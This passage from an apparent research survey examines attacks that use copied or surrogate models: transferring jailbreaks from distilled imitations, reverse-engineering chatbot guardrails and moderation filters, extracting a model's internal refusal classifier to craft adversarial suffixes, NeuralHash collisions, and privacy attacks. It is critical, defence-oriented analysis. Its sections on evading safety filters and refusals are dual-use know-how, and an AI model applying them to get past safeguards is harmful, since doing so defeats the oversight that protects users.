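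In the second test, the researchers searched for new suffixes on each student before and after distillation. Suffixes from the distilled students transferred better in all three cases and at every strength threshold. The paper charts the gains in both tests but gives no exact figures, so it establishes the direction of the effect more firmly than its size.

Weaker safety training in the student is unlikely to explain these gains. If distillation had only made the student easier to jailbreak, more inputs would have counted as strong, including many that fail on the target, and average success on the target should have tended to fall. But the paper describes no control student trained on a third model's answers. Such a control matters because the best surrogate for ChatGPT in *LoFT* had learned from Claude, and fine-tuning on Alpaca's answers accounted for about half of Mu and colleagues' success.

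The evidence that similarity makes jailbreaks transfer is also incomplete. Transfer did not rise in step with similarity during training. Angell and colleagues suggest that this is because they measured similarity in a single layer, while a jailbreak's success depends on the whole model. They acknowledge testing only three pairs of models, one training setting and one kind of new attack. All the targets were open-weight models, so the experiment does not show how much an attacker would gain against a commercial chatbot.

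Even so, the result matters for defence, because a company cannot prevent this kind of copying by refusing harmful requests. Angell and colleagues argue that training a model to refuse more firmly will not solve the problem either. They recommend separate classifiers that check the model's inputs and outputs, but did not test any. None of the studies in this section tested an imitation model against a system from 2026, and their newest commercial targets, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, date from 2024. Nor did any study use a target with a known, separate safety filter, and a chatbot's answers to harmless prompts would reveal little about what such a filter blocks.

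## Copies of safety filters and moderation classifiers

An attacker who wants a harmful answer from a commercial chatbot may have to get past both the model's training to refuse and a separate safety filter. To prepare an attack on the filter, the attacker needs a surrogate for the filter itself.

### Why a filter may be easier to copy

A filter usually has only two possible answers, "allow" and "block", so a copy doesn't have to write, translate or solve problems, as a copy of a chatbot would. When a filter blocks something, the user gets a refusal instead of an answer. An attacker can therefore send prompts, record which ones the system refuses, and train a classifier on the results.

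The tests by Zhao and colleagues support this reasoning. With a similar number of queries, the researchers copied Clarifai's two-class detector of offensive images far more faithfully than a 17-class flower classifier. An attacker may not need a copy, however. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) reports that simple image alterations, made without a surrogate, changed the decisions of three commercial moderation services.

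As with antivirus products, a copy's rate of agreement with the original filter needs to be compared with a baseline. If a filter blocks 1% of ordinary prompts, a copy that never blocks anything agrees with it on 99% of them, so a useful test must include many prompts that the filter blocks or almost blocks.

### Model refusals and filter refusals

Clarifai's label came from the classifier that the researchers were copying. A chatbot's refusal may come from the model or from the filter, and the user usually can't tell which. Let *r*(*x*) be 1 if the model would refuse prompt *x*, and *b*(*x*) be 1 if the filter would block it. If both are 0 otherwise, the attacker sees only:

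refusal(*x*) = max( *r*(*x*), *b*(*x*) )

A copy trained on these refusals learns the filter's and the model's decisions combined. How much this matters depends on how strict each one is. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) gives separate counts for a language model behind a filter called Jev. The model answered 349 of 520 harmful requests without the filter and 2 with it, because Jev blocked 517 before they reached the model. On a set of harmless prompts, Jev blocked 24 and the model refused another 3, so an attacker who blamed the filter for all of these refusals would have been right 24 times out of 27. The same assumption would mostly be wrong for a system with a lenient filter and a strict model, and an outsider doesn't know which kind of system they are dealing with.

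An attack can fail if the attacker confuses the filter's blocks with the model's refusals. Wording that hides a harmful request from the filter may not weaken the model's refusal, and wording that weakens the refusal may not get past the filter. If the copy has mostly learned the model's refusals, a search on it will target those instead of the filter. Antivirus products pose the same problem when several detectors contribute to one verdict.

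A filter's position also affects what an attacker can learn from it. *Peering Behind the Shield* (2025), a study of how outsiders might identify which filter a system uses, points out that an output filter checks the model's answer instead of the user's prompt. When such a filter blocks an answer, the attacker gets a label but never sees the text it applies to.

Some interventions don't look like refusals. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026) describes a system that rewrites some flagged answers. The user receives an ordinary-looking reply, so an attacker would probably record the prompt as allowed.

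Even obvious refusals can be hard to count automatically. *sudoLLM* (2025) found that searching for words such as "sorry" produced many false positives, for instance when a model expressed sympathy before answering a medical question, so it used another language model to recognise refusals instead. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) ran its own defended system but still had to search for particular phrases to separate refusals caused by its defences from the model's general refusals. The researchers had written the defences' replies and so knew their wording, which an outsider would have to guess.

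### The claim to have copied ChatGPT's guardrail

In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) claim to have copied the guardrails of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. They use "guardrail" to mean a mechanism that filters, changes or rejects a model's answers. They report a "rule matching rate" above 0.92 for less than $85 in API fees.

Their copy starts as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a public chatbot model. In each round of training:

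1. The copy answers a batch of prompts from a collection of jailbreaks or of *prompt injections*, which try to override a system's instructions.
2. The commercial chatbot grades each answer from 0 to 6, partly for safety or quality and partly for similarity to what it would have answered itself.
3. The copy learns by reinforcement learning to write answers that receive higher grades.
4. The copy generates new prompts from those on which it differed most from the target, and these join the training set.

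The second step is the weak point. The chatbot's language model grades the text, and its grade doesn't show whether a separate filter would have blocked that text. Yao and colleagues describe each target as a model followed by a guardrail, but none of their experiments separates the two. The model they trained is closer to an imitation language model than to a copy of a filter.

The 0.92 comes from a multiple-choice test of values that covers nine ethical and philosophical dimensions. Agreement on this test is weak evidence about which prompts a filter blocks. It may not be evidence of copying either, because developers train most chatbots towards similar values. If Llama already chose the same answers as ChatGPT on 90% of the questions before the training, the training would have added almost nothing to their agreement. Yao and colleagues do not discuss this baseline.

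They also used Llama Guard and GPT-4o to score the toxicity of answers from each copy and its target. Lower scores mean safer answers.

| Target and test prompts | Target, Llama Guard | Copy, Llama Guard | Target, GPT-4o | Copy, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, jailbreaks | 0.025 | 0.201 | 0.170 | 0.375 |
| ChatGPT, injections | 0.164 | 0.219 | 0.528 | 0.470 |
| DeepSeek, jailbreaks | 0.114 | 0.277 | 0.450 | 0.480 |
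| DeepSeek, injections | 0.151 | 0.239 | 0.490 | 0.473 |
| Qwen3, jailbreaks | 0.054 | 0.294 | 0.390 | 0.520 |
| Qwen3, injections | 0.213 | 0.253 | 0.570 | 0.560 |

On jailbreaks, Llama Guard scored the copy of ChatGPT eight times as high as ChatGPT. On injections, the copies' scores were much closer to their targets', and GPT-4o rated the copies slightly safer. But these scores are averages, so two systems with the same score may fail on entirely different prompts.

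The copies also didn't reproduce the differences between the targets. Llama Guard rated Qwen3's answers to jailbreaks as safer than DeepSeek's, but it rated the answers from Qwen3's copy as less safe than those from DeepSeek's copy. If the training had captured what was particular to each target, the copies should have ranked in the same order. The training may just have made Llama more cautious, as grades from any well-behaved chatbot might.

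In a further test, the copy of ChatGPT told malicious prompts from benign ones with 90% accuracy on the jailbreak set and missed 15% of the malicious ones. This appears to measure agreement with the dataset's labels rather than fidelity to ChatGPT. The paper's "transferability" section only tests copies trained on jailbreaks on injections, and vice versa. Yao and colleagues name preparing jailbreaks as one motive for copying a guardrail, but they don't report preparing an attack on a copy and trying it on the target.

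The study therefore shows that an attacker can cheaply use a commercial chatbot's judgements to train a public model that screens prompts fairly well, but not that the model reproduces a particular filter or helps anyone get past one. The vulnerability database of Promptfoo, which makes testing tools for language models, describes the findings as reported by the paper and not independently verified.

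A more convincing experiment would put a known filter in front of a known model and give the attacker only the final replies. The experimenter could then measure how well a copy matched the filter alone, and whether attacks prepared on the copy worked more often than attacks prepared on an unrelated public filter. However, this setup may differ from what companies deploy. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (2026), which tests filters for generated video, uses an open-source reconstruction because outsiders can't observe any vendor's deployed system, so it limits its claims to the type of filter it rebuilt.

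### A safety classifier inside the model

An attacker who has a model's weights can study its refusals separately from any filter. In *Targeting Alignment*, Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) suppose that safety training creates a kind of classifier inside a language model that determines whether the model refuses or complies. In the paper's February 2026 version, they try to extract this classifier from four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

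The researchers kept only a model's first layers and took the activations *h* at the end of the prompt. They then trained a simple classifier to predict whether the full model would refuse:

score = σ( *w* · *h* + *c* )

Training adjusts only the weights *w* and the constant *c*, and σ converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. A score above a chosen threshold means "refuse".

On ordinary prompts, these classifiers predicted the refusals of all four models well with only the first 20% of the layers. Their F1 score, which combines the share of refusals found with the share of predicted refusals that were correct, exceeded 80%. But when the researchers attacked the full models and tried the successful inputs on the classifiers, those with less than half of the layers were unreliable stand-ins. On Llama 2, the share of these inputs that also worked on the classifier exceeded 90% only when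 the classifier used more than half of the model.

The researchers then searched for adversarial suffixes on the classifiers and tried them on the full models. The best-known result is for Llama 2, which refused 518 of 520 harmful requests when no suffix was added. Suffixes prepared directly on the full model succeeded 22% of the time, while those prepared on a classifier built from half of it succeeded 70% of the time. Searching on the classifier also took about 350 seconds per request instead of 850, and needed 14 gigabytes of graphics memory instead of 31.

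Attacks prepared on half a model work better than attacks prepared on the whole, which Noirot Ferrand and colleagues attribute to the goal of the search. A direct attack looks for a suffix that produces one particular agreeing sentence, while an attack on the classifier accepts any suffix that changes "refuse" to "comply", so there are many more suffixes to find. The comparison therefore reflects the weakness of the usual direct search as much as the value of a surrogate.

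The gain is not general either, because direct attacks already succeeded 94% of the time on Qwen 2.5 and 91% on Granite, another of the four models, which left little room for improvement. The researchers also counted an attack as successful if the model stopped refusing, even if its answer contained nothing harmful. They call the 70% both a transfer rate and an attack success rate, and don't make clear whether it excludes suffixes that failed on the classifier. If it does, the comparison with 22% overstates the new method's advantage.

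The method's main limitation is that it requires the target's weights, because the surrogate consists of the target's own layers. An attacker could use it on an open-weight or stolen model, but not with API access alone. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues leave black-box use to future work. They present the method partly as a tool for *red-teamers*, who attack a model with its developer's permission to find weaknesses.

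### NeuralHash, a filter recovered from users' devices

An attacker may also obtain a filter because the company has to put it on users' devices. In August 2021, Apple announced a system for detecting known images of child sexual abuse among the photos that users upload to iCloud. Its first stage was NeuralHash, a neural network that turns an image into a 96-bit number called a *perceptual hash*. A resized or compressed version of an image should get the same hash as the original, and a different image should get a different one. *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (Apple, 2021) stresses that NeuralHash is not a classifier, because it was designed to recognise images already on a list rather than to judge new ones.

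The phone would compare each photo's hash with an encrypted list and send Apple the result in a form the phone couldn't read. An attacker can train a copy of a chatbot on its answers without having the model. Here, attackers couldn't train a copy on the system's verdicts, because they couldn't see them, but the hashing model was on the phone.

On 18 August 2021, a developer published a working reconstruction of NeuralHash. According to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021), he said he had recovered it from iOS 14.3. Hours later, someone else reported a *collision*, two clearly different images with the same hash.

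Apple told the news site Motherboard that this was a generic version of NeuralHash, not the final one. It also said it had never meant to keep the algorithm secret, and in its threat review it invited researchers to inspect the code. The system had other safeguards against false matches. An account needed about 30 matches before Apple could see anything. A second, non-public hash on Apple's servers then checked the matching images, and human reviewers made the final decision.

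Two outside experts disagreed about how much the collision mattered. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have collisions too. Nicholas Weaver, a researcher at the International Computer Science Institute, thought an attacker could do little more than send Apple's reviewers "garbage images" until the company filtered them out.

Weaver's answer is persuasive for false matches, but an attacker may instead want an illegal image to escape detection. All three safeguards operate only after NeuralHash has found matches, so an image that NeuralHash misses never reaches the second hash or the reviewers. According to the security blog Educated Guesswork, it was relatively easy to alter an image so that it evaded NeuralHash. Apple could have caught some of these images later by changing the algorithm, but it could have made such changes only occasionally.

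Collisions also occurred between unaltered images. Roboflow, a computer-vision company, reported two colliding pairs in ImageNet. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (2026), extracted NeuralHash from an iPhone and tested it on a public collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces. They found several collisions after about 65,000 hashes. An ideal 96-bit hash would need about 2⁴⁸, or 281 trillion. Apple told them it had reproduced all their results.

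The risk to users is smaller than these results suggest. A collection of that size contains about 20 billion pairs, and any matching pair counts as a collision, whereas a user would be falsely accused only after many matches with the specific images on Apple's list. Apple's own test compared 100 million innocent photographs with the list and found 3 false matches. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel acknowledge that they couldn't test real abuse material, but they consider faces relevant to it. They also found that NeuralHash often failed to match images that people would consider the same.

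Apple withdrew the detection plan after strong criticism over privacy and security, but according to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, NeuralHash is still on its devices for an undisclosed purpose. They also studied PhotoDNA, a perceptual hash. Microsoft has never fully described its design in public, but leaked code lets anyone compute PhotoDNA hashes.

An attacker who has the deployed filter itself doesn't need a copy, as with a public filter, and the company can't see the attacker's tests, as with an installed antivirus product. A second check on the company's servers can help against evasion only if it also examines what the first filter has let through.

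## Privacy attacks carried out through a copy

An attacker can also use a copy to learn about the data a company trained its model on. In *membership inference*, the attacker has a record, such as a patient's scan, and wants to know whether it was in the training data. If the company trained the model only on patients with a certain disease, learning that the scan was included reveals the patient's diagnosis. In *attribute inference*, the attacker has part of a record and wants a missing part, such as the age of a text's author. In *model inversion*, the attacker tries to reconstruct what the training records looked like, for example a person's face.

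### How training records differ from unseen ones

Models usually do better on their training records than on new ones. The simplest membership attack therefore guesses "member" whenever the target classifies a record correctly. Suppose the target is right on a share *a* of its training records and a share *b* of unseen records, and the attacker tests equal numbers of both. The share of correct guesses is then:

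½ · *a* + ½ · (1 − *b*) = ½ + ½ · (*a* − *b*)

An attacker can guess that a record was in the training data whenever the target model classifies it correctly. If the target is 99% accurate on training records and 80% accurate on unseen ones, this guess is right 59.5% of the time on an equal mix of the two. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) uses this attack as a baseline. Confidence scores allow finer distinctions, because the target may classify two records correctly but with 99.9% confidence for one and 60% for the other.

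The attacker still has to know how much confidence suggests membership. *XposedMIA* (2026) describes how Shokri and colleagues solved this in 2017 with *shadow models*. The attacker trains several models on data like the target's and knows which records went into each. The attacker then trains a classifier to distinguish these models' responses to their own training records from their responses to other records, and applies it to the target's responses. Salem and colleagues later showed that one shadow model can be enough.

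A shadow model in this sense differs from a copy because it is trained on true labels rather than the target's answers. The attacker uses it to learn how a model's outputs generally differ between records it was trained on and other records, but still has to query the target about each record. With a copy, the attacker can test any number of records without sending them to the target.

*Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces hundreds of independent shadow models with a few trained to mimic the target. It reports substantially better results than earlier attacks with less than 5% of the computation.

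A surrogate built without any contact with the target is useless for inferring membership, although it often works well for adversarial examples. If members and non-members are picked at random from the same collection, such a surrogate cannot tell them apart better than chance. Any membership information in a copy must therefore have come from the target.

### Membership inference from labels alone

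Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, tested a copy as a stand-in for image classifiers that return only a label. They call the copy a shadow model, but they train it on the target's answers. Their attacker:

1. collects images from the same distribution as the target's training data;
2. has the target label them;
3. trains a copy on these labels;
4. gives the copy the image in question and computes its loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the copy assigns to the image's true label;
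5. guesses "member" if the loss is below a threshold.

The loss is about 0.05 if the copy gives the true label a probability of 0.95, and about 0.92 if it gives a probability of 0.4. The attacker needs to know the true label and have a good supply of similar images, which may be hard to get for medical or other private data.

Li and Zhang attacked six target models on each of four datasets, with training sets of different sizes. They measured success by the AUROC, the chance that an attack rates a random member of the training set as more likely to be a member than a random non-member. On the most overfitted CIFAR-10 target, the attack through the copy reached an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.815 for the simple baseline. It also beat the baseline on traffic signs, but only matched it on CIFAR-100 and a set of faces. Li and Zhang attribute this to the smaller supply of outside images for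 those two datasets. In a further test on CIFAR-100, the attack improved as they added images.

The 0.94 comes from a target that few companies would deploy. For an attack that outputs only yes or no, the AUROC equals ½ + ½ · (*a* − *b*), so a baseline of 0.815 implies that the target was about 63 percentage points more accurate on its training images than on new ones. Even if it classified every training image correctly, it would have classified only about 37% of new ones correctly.

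The copy was trained on neither the members nor the non-members, yet it responded to them differently. Li and Zhang explain this by distance from the decision boundary. A target's training images tend to lie further from its boundary than unseen images do, and the same tends to hold for a copy that learns a similar boundary. They estimated a lower bound on the change needed to alter an image's predicted label. For the most overfitted CIFAR-10 target, the average bound was 0.181 for members and 0.091 for non-members. For its copy, the averages were 0.182 and 0.085. The pattern was less reliable for other targets. One CIFAR-10 copy had a slightly larger average for non-members, although its target did not.

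### Why average accuracy can mislead

Li and Zhang tested equal numbers of members and non-members and summarised each attack by its AUROC. Neither average accuracy nor the AUROC shows whether an attacker can be sure about any particular record. To measure this, researchers report the *true-positive rate* (the share of members the attack flags) at a very low *false-positive rate* (the share of non-members it flags).

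The table compares two attacks on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. The first is hypothetical, and the second uses the rates of a real attack described below.

| | Invented attack | Cautious attack |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 10,000 (100%) | 10 (0.1%) |
| Non-members flagged | 5,000 (50%) | 1 (0.01%) |
| Average accuracy | 75% | 50.05% |
| Flagged records that are members | 67% | 91% |

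The cautious attack is right about ten of the eleven people it identifies as members, which matters a great deal to those ten, even though its average accuracy is barely better than chance. The other attack does little more than correctly rule out half of the non-members.

The share of correct accusations also depends on the proportion of members among the candidates. If only one candidate in 100 is a member, it falls to about 2% for the invented attack and 9% for the cautious one. The attacker then needs a still lower false-positive rate, and a result from a balanced test set will make the attack look far more reliable than it is.

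### How a copy can leak records it never saw

Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) studied privacy attacks through distilled models in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*. In distillation, a "student" model learns from a "teacher" model. Developers had hoped this would protect the teacher's training data, since the student never sees it. In extraction, the target is the teacher and the copy is the student.

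The researchers used an attack called LiRA, which needs many shadow models. Half of these have the record in question in their training data and half do not. For each half, the attacker fits a bell curve to the scores that the models give the record's correct class. If the model under attack gives a score *s*, the evidence for membership is:

*p*(*s* | record in training data) / *p*(*s* | record not in training data)

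In the stronger version for distillation, the attacker repeats the whole process, training shadow teachers and distilling each into a shadow student. This requires knowing which inputs the student learned from, which the attacker does in an extraction attack because they chose them. The attacker also needs data like the teacher's and a lot of computing power. Each attack used about 100 shadow models, and the experiments on CIFAR-10 required training nearly 30,000 small models in all.

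Distillation reduced leakage on average, but some records stayed almost as exposed as before. For 5% of the teacher's records, the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and by less than 5 and 4 points on two tabular datasets.

To find out how the information reaches the student, Jagielski and colleagues designed an attack that uses only the teacher's outputs on the student's training images, without querying any model on the record in question. In one case, the record was a photograph of a red parrot. From the teacher's outputs on ten other images, the attack could tell with 73% accuracy whether the parrot had been in the teacher's training data. Only two of the ten images showed birds. Most of the others had similar red colours, and a teacher trained on the parrot scored them as slightly more bird-like.

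A training record therefore changes the target's answers to other inputs, and a copy trained on those answers picks up the change. Most answers contain nothing useful about a given record, so the attack kept only the ten most informative images for each record and used the score for the record's own class. These two refinements improved the attack from no better than chance to flagging 0.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the rates given above for the cautious attack.

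In principle, a copy cannot leak more about the target's training data than the target does. The attacker builds the copy from the target's answers and their own materials, so anything the copy contains about the training data was already in those answers. This follows from the *data processing inequality*, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source. However, the limit applies only to the best possible attack. Jagielski and colleagues got better results by attacking the student than by analysing the answers it had learned from, apparently because training the student made the information easier to find.

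The attacker can influence how much the copy reveals about the teacher's training records. When the student's images included near-duplicates of those records, the records became more exposed, so a copier interested in one person could send images that closely resemble that person's record. More detailed answers from the teacher also increased exposure somewhat. Distillation often uses a setting called *temperature*, which spreads the teacher's probabilities more evenly across the classes when high and concentrates them on one class when low. Lowering it from 4 to 0.1 cut the attack's true-positive rate to about a quarter, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A target that returns only labels probably reveals even less, but Li and Zhang found that it can still reveal something.

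Researchers have also used membership inference to judge copies. *Marich* (2023), which proposes a way to choose extraction queries from public data, ran membership attacks on its copies and on copies made with competing methods. In most cases, its copies came closest to the target in how they separated the target's training examples from other data. Someone copying a model to attack its training data could use this test to choose an extraction method, but would need to know some of the target's training examples.

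### Inferring attributes through a copied text classifier

The remaining attacks do not need to establish whether a record was in the target's training data. In *Killing One Bird with Two Stones*, Chen, He and colleagues (2021) copied text classifiers built on the public language model BERT, then used the copies to guess facts about texts. The researchers had trained the target classifiers themselves to sort news articles and blog posts by topic and customer reviews by how positive they were.

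The attacker first trains a copy on the probabilities that the target returns. The copy turns each text into a list of numbers before classifying it. The attacker trains a small second network to predict a sensitive attribute from this list, using other texts for which the attribute is known. The attacker then gives the copy a text from the target's training set, without the attribute, and the second network predicts the attribute from the resulting list.

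The table gives the results for copies trained with as many queries as the target had training texts. The queries came from other collections of news or reviews. For news, the attribute was which of five people an article mentioned, and the score is F1. For blogs and reviews, the attribute was the author's age group and gender, and the score is average accuracy. Chen and colleagues report the complements of these figures to measure privacy.

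| What the attacker used | News | Blogs | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common value | 50.1% | 50.4% | 61.9% |
| Public BERT without further training | 30.6% | 56.0% | 50.6% |
| The copy | 84.2% | 65.7% | 64.0% |

The gain is large for news and moderate for blogs. For reviews, the copy beat a constant guess by only about 2 percentage points. Public BERT is also a weak baseline, because it did worse than a constant guess on two of the three datasets.

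A better baseline would be an independent surrogate, a BERT model fine-tuned to classify the same kind of text without the target's answers. Such a surrogate is no use for membership inference, but it might do nearly as well as the copy at attribute inference. A model trained to sort news by topic may well be good at guessing which politician or athlete an article is about, whoever labelled its training data. Chen and colleagues did not test an independent surrogate, and they report results only for texts from the target's training set. If the copy did equally well on texts outside that set, the attack would show that writing reveals facts about people, not that the target had leaked its training data.

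A follow-up, *Extracted BERT Model Leaks More Information than You Think!* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2022), gives further reason to doubt that the leaked information came from the target. It compares copies of the blog classifier made with different numbers of news articles as queries. On a task with ten topics, one copy classified 18.04% of blog posts correctly and another classified 87.64% correctly. The attack guessed age and gender with 64.4% accuracy using the first copy and 64.6% using the second. If the information had come from the target, the second copy should have leaked more, because it had learned much more from the target.

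He and colleagues also tested defences against copying, including one of their own that returns almost equal probabilities for the most and least likely classes and zero for all others. On blogs, their own defence cut the copy's accuracy from 88.16% to 48.29% but left attribute inference practically unchanged. On news, adding noise to the probabilities made attribute inference slightly more successful, while returning only labels helped most, lowering the attack's score from 84.2% to 77.5%. They conclude that defences against extraction do not protect privacy. It is equally plausible that much of the attack's success never depended on the target's answers, in which case no change to those answers could prevent it.

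### Reconstructing faces through a surrogate

Model inversion benefits more clearly from copying. In *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer*, Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023) attacked face recognisers that return only a person's name. The attacker tries to produce an image that resembles a given person in the training set, using public photographs of other people.

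With white-box access, an attacker would use a generator *G* to turn a list of random numbers *z* into a realistic face, and search for the face that the target most confidently assigns to person *y*:

maximise log *P*(*y* | *G*(*z*)) over *z*

A target that returns only labels provides neither the probability *P* nor its gradient, so Nguyen and colleagues take both from a copy. They train the generator and the copy together. The generator produces faces, the target labels them, the copy learns from the labels, and the copy's feedback trains the generator to produce a requested person more reliably. The copy also learns to tell generated faces from the public photographs, which pushes the generator to make realistic faces.

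The main comparison was with BREPMI, an earlier method that searches by querying the target directly. The private photographs came from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. A separate classifier, trained on those photographs, was used to check whether each reconstruction showed the right person. The table gives the share of reconstructions that passed this check for the best version of the new method, which used several copies at once.

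| Target and public photographs | Direct search | Through copies |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet64, other people from CelebA | 73.93% | 93.93% |
| Two targets hardened against inversion by different methods, other people from CelebA | 37.40% and 39.20% | 60.73% and 60.33% |
| FaceNet64, photographs from a different collection | 43.00% | 62.07% |

Using copies also took fewer queries to the FaceNet64 target in the first row, 12.66 million compared with 17.98 million, though that is still an enormous number for a commercial service. People who compared reconstructions with real photographs preferred those made through copies 64.3% of the time, a smaller advantage than the classifier's results suggest.

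In a separate test with an older inversion method, Nguyen and colleagues trained a copy using the target's labels for the public photographs. Reconstructions through this copy succeeded 5.87% of the time, compared with 42.07% for a copy trained on generated faces. Some people in the private set resemble hardly anyone in the public photographs, so the target seldom assigned their names to a photograph and the copy learned little about them. Balancing the number of photographs per person raised the success rate only to 9.60%.

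Nguyen and colleagues argue that a copy trained on labels is confident about the same faces as its target because networks learn simple, general patterns first. Both models therefore become confident about a face that clearly shows a person's typical features, while an unusual image of the same person remains hard for both. In their measurements, the target seldom gave a low probability to faces that the copy rated as very likely.

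The result is a likeness of a person rather than a particular training photograph. The attack also needs the target to have a separate class for each person. On a medical scan classifier with classes such as "tumour", the same search would produce a typical tumour, which reveals much less about any patient.

### Surrogates in membership attacks on language models

For language models, the attack method again depends on the attacker's access. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026) distinguishes a grey-box attacker, who can see how the model splits text into tokens and perhaps each token's score, from a black-box attacker, who sees only generated text. The paper describes black-box access as typical of commercial services.

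A grey-box attacker can compute how probable the target finds a text, but common phrases are probable under any language model. The attacker therefore compares the target with a *reference model*:

score = log *p*(text | target) − log *p*(text | reference)

One attack of this kind, SPV-MIA, trains its reference model on text generated by the target, according to *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025). The reference model is a copy of the target, but the attacker subtracts its score from the target's instead of testing the copy in the target's place. A perfect copy would be useless here because the difference would be zero for every text. The attack works only if the copy picks up the target's general style but not its memory of individual records.

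Surrogates can also help when the target returns only text. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) has the target predict each next token of a text and measures how close each prediction is in meaning to the real token. It uses an open model, which is not a copy of the target, to learn how to convert that closeness into an estimated probability. Two other attacks use no surrogate and instead sample many continuations from the target. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, use the samples to estimate probabilities, and *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) checks how much of the real text reappears in them. The latter found GPT-4o and other newer models more resistant than older ones.

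*Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that student language models reveal which records were in the teacher's private training data, and that how much they reveal depends on the distillation method. It distinguishes this from *memorisation*, in which a student reproduces a training text word for word, and finds that the two do not reliably go together.

Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026), in *Leaky Students*, studied records that a teacher model consults while it trains a student model. The student answers a question, and the teacher, which can see a confidential reference answer that the student cannot, shows the student which next token it would have preferred at each point. To find out whether a record was used, the attacker has the student write eight answers. For each token, the attacker compares the student's probability with the highest probability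 given by any of eight reference models trained without that record. Tokens count fully if the student's probability is higher, and only a little otherwise.

Across fifteen students, this attack had an average AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.614 for the best earlier attack on each student. It also had the highest true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1% on every student. But most of the improvement came from examining the student's own answers, since the best earlier attack reached 0.826 when Lu and colleagues applied it to those answers. The attacker needs token probabilities, the student's original public model, the teacher and the training settings, which an outsider would rarely have. *ImpMIA* (2025) makes the same objection to the strongest attacks that use reference models in general.

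Attacks without such advantages often perform poorly. *Membership Inference Risks in Quantized Models* (2025) found, as earlier researchers had, that most black-box attacks on its language models did no better than guessing. Only the attacks that used a pool of reference models were competitive, and they required the most computation.

Higher scores sometimes result from how the test set was chosen. Outsiders rarely know what a commercial model was trained on, so a tester might treat old web pages as members of the training set and pages published after the model's training as non-members. The two groups then differ in dates, names and topics. An attack could separate them by whether they mention recent events, and would score well even if the model had kept no trace of any individual page. The same problem arises if the members are mostly encyclopaedia articles and the non-members are mostly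 news.

Random assignment avoids the problem, but it requires a model whose training data the tester controls. For other models, a tester can run the same attack on an independent model trained on neither group. If the attack still separates the groups, at least part of its success comes from differences between the texts, not from the target's training.

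## Copying first compared with querying the target directly

An attacker who can query a target can attack it directly, without first building a copy. They can alter an input, send it, check whether the answer moved closer to a wrong one, and keep adjusting until the target makes a mistake. Copying first makes sense only if it reduces the total resources the attacks require or makes them harder to detect.

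### Evasion without recovering the boundary

Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek gave the problem its standard form in 2005. An attacker has a message that a spam filter flags and wants the smallest change that gets it through. The filter sees the message as a list of *D* features, such as how often each word occurs. The cost of changing the original message *a* into *x* is:

cost(*x*) = *c*₁|*x*₁ − *a*₁| + … + *c*_D|*x*_D − *a*_D|

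Each weight *c* measures how much the attacker minds changing that feature. The attacker succeeds by finding an unflagged message whose total weighted change is at most 1 + ε times the lowest possible. Lowd and Meek called this task "adversarial classifier reverse engineering", and their method for linear classifiers recovered the decision boundary. It found where the boundary crossed the path between a flagged and an unflagged message, then used one search per feature to work out the boundary's slope.

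Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) showed in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* that the attacker can skip copying the model when either the flagged inputs or the allowed ones form a *convex* set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The result covers linear classifiers and anomaly detectors that accept everything within a certain distance of normal traffic.

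The simpler case is a convex flagged set. All messages of cost *C* or less form a diamond-shaped region around the original, with 2*D* corners that each change a single feature. If the filter flags every corner, it also flags everything between them because the flagged set is convex, so no message in the region can get through. If it lets one corner through, the attacker has a working message of cost *C*. At most 2*D* queries therefore show whether any message of cost *C* or less can get through, and the attacker can repeat the test at a higher or lower cost.

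Suppose the filter uses 100 features, the attacker knows an allowed message of cost 64, and nothing below cost 1 gets through. The attacker first tests cost 8, the geometric mean of 1 and 64. Getting within 10% of the lowest cost takes six rounds of at most 200 queries each, or at most 1,200 in all. The attacker then has a nearly optimal message but still knows very little about the rest of the boundary. The number of queries needed to recover the whole boundary of a general convex set can grow exponentially with the number of features.

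Even for linear classifiers, where recovery is feasible, a refined version of the direct search needs fewer queries in the worst case than Lowd and Meek's method. But this comparison covers only one message. An attacker who has recovered a linear boundary can work out the best change to every later message without further queries, whereas a direct searcher has to search again for each one.

The guarantee also depends heavily on how the attacker measures distance between inputs. With the straight-line distance commonly used for images, every method needs exponentially many queries in the worst case if the flagged set is convex. Nelson and colleagues prove a lower bound that exceeds 10³⁷ queries for 100 features and a 10% tolerance. If the allowed set is convex instead, their method needs on the order of *D*⁵ queries, where *D* is the number of features. That is 10 billion queries for 100 features,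 ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The theory also assumes that the attacker knows the features, faces a filter that never changes, and can query any combination of feature values without having to write an email that produces them. It generally does not cover neural networks, because the regions on either side of their decision boundaries need not be convex. The result therefore shows that an attacker does not need a copy in principle, but it does not establish whether copying first or querying directly takes less effort against a commercial image classifier.

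### Direct search on image classifiers

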